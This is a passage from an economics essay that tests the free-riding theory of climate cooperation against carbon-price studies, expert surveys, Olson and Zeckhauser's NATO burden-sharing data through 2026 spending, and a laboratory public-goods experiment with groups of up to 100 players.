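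Schmidt and colleagues also describe Levi and co-authors' study of more than 200 national and regional jurisdictions. The best predictors of carbon prices were good government and public belief in climate change, and the main barrier was the use of fossil fuels. These correlations don't establish causes, because a carbon price also reduces the use of fossil fuels.

The two explanations can both be true. Most carbon prices are well below the worldwide damage from a ton of emissions, as we would expect if governments ignored most of the benefit to foreigners or if domestic opponents blocked higher prices. Opponents can also cite other countries' inaction as an argument against higher prices, so free-riding can affect policy through domestic politics.

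### What experts think

Surveyed experts also give free-riding a smaller role than the theory does. Kornek and co-authors (2020) asked experts from the UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, about the obstacles to cutting emissions. Schmidt and colleagues report that respondents considered opposition from special interests, such as high-emission industries, the most important obstacle. They rated free-riding as very or extremely important less often than most other obstacles on the list.

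This evidence shows what informed people believe, and they may be wrong. Domestic opposition is easy to see because lobbyists and protesters act in public, but a government can discount benefits to foreigners and leave little trace. The experts' judgement is still useful, since many of them have watched governments make decisions.

Drupp, Nesje and Schmidt (2022) asked researchers who had published on carbon pricing what price they would recommend. On average, the researchers recommended a higher price for a single country acting alone than for the whole world, provided the country could use border charges. A free-riding government would set a lower price when acting alone, because it would count only the damage to its own people.

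Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been thinking of the whole world's welfare while expecting other governments not to. If each extra ton of emissions does more damage than the one before, the next ton is especially harmful when most governments do little and emissions are high. A government that cared about everyone in the world would then set a higher price on emissions than would be best if all countries cooperated. This would explain the experts' answers, but it isn't evidence of how governments behave, since the experts were giving advice and did not have to win an election.

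### Why some small countries do more

In the model, a small country has no reason to do as much as Sweden or Denmark. Greaker and colleagues consider several explanations for ambitious Nordic policy, including a wish to speed up the development of clean technology and a moral duty to do a fair share of the global effort, but decline to say which is most likely. They suggest that if the aim is to speed up clean technology, policy should focus on technologies with a large market outside the Nordic countries.

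A country may also persuade others by example. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) studied whether this happens with carbon pricing in *The International Diffusion of Policies for Climate Change Mitigation*. The published version, *Global benefits of the international diffusion of carbon pricing policies*, finds that one country's adoption of a carbon price makes later adoption elsewhere more likely, raising the probability for a neighbouring country by several percentage points on average. Simulations suggest that for many countries, the resulting emissions cuts abroad could be larger than the cuts at home.

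Influence of this kind gives even a selfish government a reason to do more, because its people also benefit from the cuts abroad. But it cannot explain the highest prices. If every ton that Sweden cut led other countries to cut two more, Sweden's predicted price would triple from about 20 cents to about 60 cents. Explaining a price of 67 dollars would still require some other motive, such as concern for people elsewhere.

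### What it would cost if small countries abstained

If small countries did behave as the model predicts, the loss would be large. In the Guardian's count, mentioned earlier, countries that each emitted less than 2 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide together produced 32.8 per cent of the total in 2024. If they cut nothing, the larger emitters would have to cut their own emissions by 74 per cent, rather than 50, to halve the world total. If the cost of cutting rises with the square of the percentage cut, this would cost about 50 per cent more than if every country cut its emissions by half. Even if the larger emitters cut their emissions to zero, world emissions would fall by only about two-thirds.

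Countries that each produce less than 1 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases together emit roughly a quarter of the total. If they alone made no cuts, the other countries would have to cut their emissions by about 67 per cent to halve the world total, which would cost a third more than sharing the cuts equally.

The members of the European Union are all below the 2 per cent line, but they are not free to abstain because their climate targets are law. Together they produce about a fifth of the emissions from countries below the line. If the other countries below it abstained, the larger emitters and the Union would have to cut their emissions by about 68 per cent.

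A single small country makes almost no difference to these figures. If a country with half a per cent of world emissions cut nothing, the others would have to cut by 50.25 per cent instead of 50 to halve the total. The effect becomes serious only when many small countries do the same.

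## Evidence from military alliances and laboratory groups

Military alliances give a longer record of how governments share a burden than carbon prices do. Olson claimed that small members of a group contribute less than their share. Long before economists modelled climate treaties, this claim led them to look for free-riding in NATO, the alliance of European and North American countries founded in 1949.

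### Olson's "exploitation" of the great by the small

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, asked how much of a shared good the members of a group will provide if each considers only its own interest. He measured a member's size by its share of the group's benefit. If a group campaigns for lower property taxes, for example, the owner of a large estate gains more from the same tax cut than the owner of a small cottage. Each member pays for more campaigning only as long as its share of the extra benefit exceeds the full extra cost.

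Suppose two landowners campaign together and the larger gets two-thirds of the benefit. The first unit of campaigning is worth 60 to the pair, each further unit is worth 5 less than the one before, and every unit costs 11. Acting alone, the smaller owner would buy six units and the larger would buy nine. But once the larger owner has bought nine, a tenth is worth only 5 to the smaller owner, who therefore buys none. The larger owner pays the full 99 and comes out 141 ahead, while the smaller gains 120 without paying anything.

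Olson called this "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones. He also concluded that unequal groups provide more of the good than equal ones. If each landowner got half the benefit, the two would buy only eight units between them, two fewer than would be best for the pair.

The result is more extreme than in the population model because every unit of campaigning costs the same, so the smaller owner has no cheap units to buy. Olson acknowledged that the largest member would not usually pay for everything. A member that has already paid a lot is more reluctant to pay because it has less money left, while a member that enjoys the good for free is in effect richer and may buy a little more.

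He also doubted that the large member could bargain the small one into contributing more. It could threaten to provide less, but it would suffer more than the small member if it did. Even if the threat worked, the large member would gain little, because the small member has little to give.

### Allies choose how much to contribute

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied this reasoning to NATO. They treated an alliance's forces as a public good because the same forces can deter an attack on several countries. They argued that once NATO was defending Germany and France, the extra cost of defending Belgium was negligible.

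Olson and Zeckhauser imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that differ only in that the first has twice the population and twice the national income. If Big Atlantis also provides twice the forces, the burden is proportional. Both countries enjoy the same total protection, but an extra unit is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis and costs both countries the same, so either Big Atlantis will want to spend more or Little Atlantis will want to spend less.

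The participation condition concerns whether a country joins an agreement. NATO's members have already joined, and each sets its own military budget, so the alliance resembles the model's world without an agreement. Its budgets therefore cannot show whether a small country would accept a burden that others set for it.

Joining NATO also costs a small country much less than joining the model's coalition. The treaty does not fix how much each member contributes, and its promise of mutual defence covers only members. Small countries have mostly wanted to join. Olson and Zeckhauser thought the treaty put the large allies at a disadvantage, because once they had signed it, they could no longer threaten to leave a reluctant small ally undefended. In their view, the countries with a reason to stay out are those that sit behind an ally and would have its protection anyway.

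### The test on fourteen allies

Olson and Zeckhauser predicted that allies with larger national incomes would spend a larger share of that income on defence. They tested this with 1964 figures for 14 NATO members.

| Ally | National product (billions of dollars) | Share spent on defence |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 569.0 | 9.0% |
| Germany | 88.9 | 5.5% |
| United Kingdom | 79.5 | 7.0% |
| France | 73.4 | 6.7% |
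| Italy | 43.6 | 4.1% |
| Canada | 38.1 | 4.4% |
| Netherlands | 15.0 | 4.9% |
| Belgium | 13.4 | 3.7% |
| Denmark | 7.7 | 3.3% |
| Turkey | 6.7 | 5.8% |
| Norway | 5.6 | 3.9% |
| Greece | 4.3 | 4.2% |
| Portugal | 2.9 | 7.7% |
| Luxembourg | 0.5 | 1.7% |

Olson and Zeckhauser ranked the allies by national product and by the share of it they spent on defence. The correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 if they matched exactly and about 0 if they were unrelated, was 0.49, just significant at the 5 per cent level. For 1960 the correlation was 0.635. The relationship held when Olson and Zeckhauser controlled for income per head, to check whether the larger allies spent a larger share only because their people were richer.

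The evidence is weaker than the overall correlation suggests, because with only fourteen countries the result depends heavily on one or two of them. The United States ranks first in both economic size and defence share, and Luxembourg ranks last in both. Without those two, the correlation among the other twelve allies falls to 0.19, which is far from significant. But Portugal alone accounts for half of the remaining disagreement between the rankings. It had the second-smallest economy and the second-highest defence share, and it was fighting an independence movement in Angola, which had nothing to do with NATO. Leaving out only Portugal raises the correlation to about 0.73.

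Olson and Zeckhauser looked for the same pattern in the United Nations and in foreign aid. Among 97 UN members, those with larger economies tended to come closer to paying their assessed contributions in full, or to exceed them by more (correlation 0.40). Among rich countries that gave aid, the correlation between national income and the share of it given as aid was 0.77 in one set of figures and 0.44 in another. The second correlation was not quite statistically significant, and they left the question open.

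### When allies split the bill

Their most convincing evidence comes from the NATO costs that the allies shared by negotiated percentages. These costs covered common supply depots, pipelines and similar facilities, whereas each country pays for its own army. The table compares three countries' shares of the total for the 14 allies around 1960.

| Ally | Share of national income | Share of military budgets | Share of common facilities |
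|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63% | 74% | 37% |
| Germany | 8% | 4% | 14% |
| Norway | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

The pattern reversed for common facilities, as allies with larger national incomes tended to spend a smaller percentage of that income on them (a correlation of −0.54).

Cost-sharing gives a small ally more for each dollar it spends. If Norway buys a tank, it pays the full price, though other countries get part of the benefit. When it pays 2 per cent of the cost of every pipeline, its allies add $49 to each dollar it contributes. If every ally's share of the cost matched its share of the benefit, all of them would want the same amount, which would also be the best amount for the group. Olson and Zeckhauser cite a proposal by the economist Thomas Schelling to fix each ally's share of total spending in this way and leave the total open.

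Cost-sharing does not fully explain why small allies contributed as much as they did. The facilities were in continental Europe, and the host countries earned foreign currency from their construction and eventually owned them. The facilities also cost little compared with armies, so a small ally could gain some prestige at little expense by paying more than its share.

Climate agreements rarely work this way, because each country pays for its own cuts. The Multilateral Fund is closer, since its donors divide an agreed budget by formula.

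### Why the pattern weakened

Later figures fit the hypothesis less well. Buchholz and Sandler report that by 2000, Greece and Turkey were spending larger shares of their output on defence than the much richer United Kingdom and Germany. They attribute this to grievances between Greece and Turkey, which made each value its own defence more.

Olson and Zeckhauser had anticipated such cases. A country whose forces serve its own purposes as well as the alliance's has a reason to spend on them regardless of its size. They concluded, paradoxically, that suspicion among allies can increase an alliance's forces, and asked how much smaller the armies of NATO's small members would be without their "private fears and quarrels".

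NATO's strategy also affected how far allies could free-ride. An American threat of nuclear retaliation can cover an extra ally at almost no cost, but a brigade in Norway cannot also defend Turkey's border. Allies can therefore leave less of their defence to others when their safety depends more on troops on their own soil. From 1967, NATO planned to rely more on conventional forces in the early stages of a war.

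The pattern has weakened in foreign aid as well. Buchholz and Sandler point out that Sweden, Denmark and Norway give much larger shares of their output in aid than the United States does. In 2000, Denmark also devoted a larger share of its output to peacekeeping than any other NATO ally, although its economy ranked 13th of the 18 they compared.

### Spending in 2026

NATO's latest estimates nearly reverse the 1964 ranking. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, reports the alliance's July figures. The three Baltic states, which have some of the smallest economies in the alliance, expect to spend the largest shares of GDP this year: Lithuania 5.33 per cent, Estonia 5.11 per cent and Latvia 4.92 per cent. Poland follows at 4.68 per cent and Greece at 3.65 per cent. The United States is in the next group, with Denmark, Norway and Sweden, at between 3 and 3.5 per cent.

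Small size alone does not put a country at the top for defence spending as a share of GDP. Slovenia, whose economy is larger than Estonia's, comes last at 1.61 per cent, and ten allies are only slightly above 2 per cent.

According to NATO (2026), the European allies and Canada raised their combined defence spending from 1.4 per cent of GDP in 2014 to 2.3 per cent in 2025. The National (2026) reports that American spending fell from 3.71 per cent of GDP to about 3.2 per cent over roughly the same period, and that Poland, the Baltic states, Norway and Denmark made some of the biggest increases.

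The old pattern survives in part, as the largest ally still spends more than its share. According to Airforce Technology (2026), the United States accounted for 52 per cent of the allies' combined GDP in 2025 and 60 per cent of their defence spending. Its share of spending was about 1.15 times its share of output, compared with about 1.18 times in 1960. But much of the American budget pays for forces in Asia and elsewhere, so the comparison overstates the country's contribution to NATO.

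*The Secretary General's Annual Report 2025* (NATO, 2026) stated in March that every ally had reached 2 per cent of GDP in 2025, but the July revision, based on what governments had actually spent, put Czechia, Slovenia and Albania below that level. NATO counts military pensions but not weapons given directly to Ukraine, so its figures understate the effort of governments that have sent a lot.

### Does the threat from Russia explain the reversal?

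Buchholz and Sandler would expect a country that feels more threatened to value defence more and so contribute more, whatever its size. Poland's spending fits this expectation. It rose from 2.21 per cent of GDP in 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, to 3.26, 3.76 and 4.3 per cent over the next three years, according to bne IntelliNews' *Poland records highest Nato defence spending share in 2025* (2026). Because Poland's view of the danger changed in those years while its place in the alliance hardly did, this is better evidence than a comparison between countries, which differ in many other ways.

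It matters, however, how the threat raises spending. Suppose military spending worked like abatement in the population model, with national income measuring size, and all of it went towards a defence the allies shared equally. Because the American economy is several hundred times as large as Estonia's, Estonia would spend a larger share of its income than the United States only if Estonians valued the common defence several hundred times as much for each dollar of income. Even a country on Russia's border might not care that much more about the defence of Portugal or Canada.

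A likelier explanation is that Estonia's military spending protects Estonia more than it protects its allies. Its troops would be the first to meet an invasion of Estonia, and they do much less for Portugal. If this explanation is right, high spending by small allies near Russia is consistent with Olson's claim. His claim concerns goods that everyone in the group enjoys, and much of today's military spending does not buy such goods. A ton of emissions cut in Estonia benefits Estonians no more than a ton cut in Portugal, so the Baltic states' defence budgets are weak evidence about whether small countries will cut emissions.

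Doubts about American protection also reduce free-riding, because an ally that cannot count on others has to buy more of its own defence. Olson and Zeckhauser thought an American threat to withdraw had little credibility, since the United States would itself suffer if its allies fell to an enemy. If European governments now take the possibility of withdrawal seriously, they can expect less American protection to free-ride on.

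Pressure from allies may also have played a part. NATO's members agreed on a guideline of 2 per cent of GDP in 2006, committed to it more firmly in 2014, and in 2025 promised 5 per cent by 2035, including 3.5 per cent for core defence. The target has probably influenced budgets, because many allies now spend just above 2 per cent, and differences in size or threat would not produce such a cluster. UK Defence Journal lists Luxembourg, which is small, rich and far from Russia, among the allies whose spending has grown fastest since 2014, up 367 per cent in real terms. But in 2014, eight years after the guideline, the European allies and Canada were still spending only 1.4 per cent, so the target seems to have worked mainly once the danger had become obvious.

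### Groups of 60 and 100

Governments differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of size, but in a laboratory, researchers can control what each player gains and pays. In *Public good provision by large groups*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019) tested another of Olson's claims, that large groups fail to provide a shared good because no single member's contribution makes a noticeable difference.

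One experiment linked laboratories at four German universities so that up to 100 students could play together. In each of ten rounds, every player received 1.20 euros and decided how much to keep and how much to put into a common pot. Every member of the group received a fixed return for each euro in the pot. In some groups of 100 the return was 4 cents, so a player who gave a euro lost 96 cents, while the group received 4 euros. If everyone gave everything, each would end the round with 4.80 euros. In every version of the game, a player who cares only about their own earnings gives nothing.

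Eight groups played each version. The last three columns give the average contribution as a share of what players received.

| Group size | Return to each member per euro | Return to the whole group per euro | First round | Last round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25 cents | €2.00 | 41.8% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
| 60 | 2 cents | €1.20 | 26.3% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| 60 | 4 cents | €2.40 | 35.6% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
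| 100 | 2 cents | €2.00 | 32.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 4 cents | €4.00 | 39.1% | 7.7% | 22.8% |

Players with almost no influence on the outcome still contributed, and groups of 100 gave slightly more than groups of 60 at the same return per euro. Weimann and colleagues conclude that large groups can provide a public good in the same way as small ones. In support of this, the average contribution in groups of 100 with the higher return did not differ significantly from that in groups of eight.

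The other rows are less encouraging. Each euro contributed brought the whole group 2 euros both in the groups of eight and in the groups of 100 with the lower return, but the small groups gave twice as much. Individual influence therefore mattered, though less than Olson thought. Contributions also fell steadily in every version. Weimann and colleagues attribute the decline to people who are willing to give if others do, but who give less once they learn that others are giving less than they are.

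Weimann and colleagues think people cooperate more when the benefit of cooperating is easier to see. They measure this by how far each member's return from a contribution exceeds the minimum at which contributing benefits the group, which is one divided by the number of members. In a group of 60, that minimum is 1.67 cents per 100 cents contributed. Groups of 60 with a return of 2 cents, barely above the minimum, gave the least. The researchers devised this explanation after seeing the first results, then tested it in eight more versions with groups of 20 to 60 and found that it held. In all, 5,160 people took part.

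### From students to governments

A player in a group of 100 receives 1 per cent of the total benefit of a contribution. Germany, with about 1 per cent of the world's people, is in roughly the same position when it cuts emissions. In the population model, a selfish government of that size would set a target about 1 per cent as large as the one that is best for the world. The students gave between 13 and 23 per cent of what would have been best for their group, and about 4 to 8 per cent in the last round. If governments behaved like these students, countries of Germany's size would cut emissions considerably more than the model predicts, but far less than would be best for the world.

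Governments would probably behave differently from the students. A student who contributed everything could lose at most about 12 euros over the whole game, whereas a finance minister who raises energy prices may lose office. Students also decided for themselves, while governments spend other people's money and answer to voters who may dislike paying for foreigners. Other differences make cooperation easier for governments, which can talk to each other, sign treaties and respond to particular countries. The students saw only the group's average contribution and could not punish anyone.

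All the students had the same money and the same return, so the experiment does not test whether those with less at stake give a smaller share. Giving some players more money would not test it either. Selfish players in this game would give nothing whether they were rich or poor, so any difference in what the two groups gave would reflect their ideas of fairness. A test of Olson's claim needs payoffs that give players with a larger stake a selfish reason to contribute more, as the rising costs in the population model do.

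The students also could not choose whether to belong to the group, so their contributions, like NATO's budgets, do not test the participation condition. An experimenter could test it by using the population model's payoffs with three players representing countries of 100, 60 and 10 people. If the players were selfish, the two representing the larger countries would form an agreement, and the third would stay out unless the other two offered a large enough payment. If the third player joined without such a payment, that player would be accepting a loss for the benefit of the others, as the students did when they gave.
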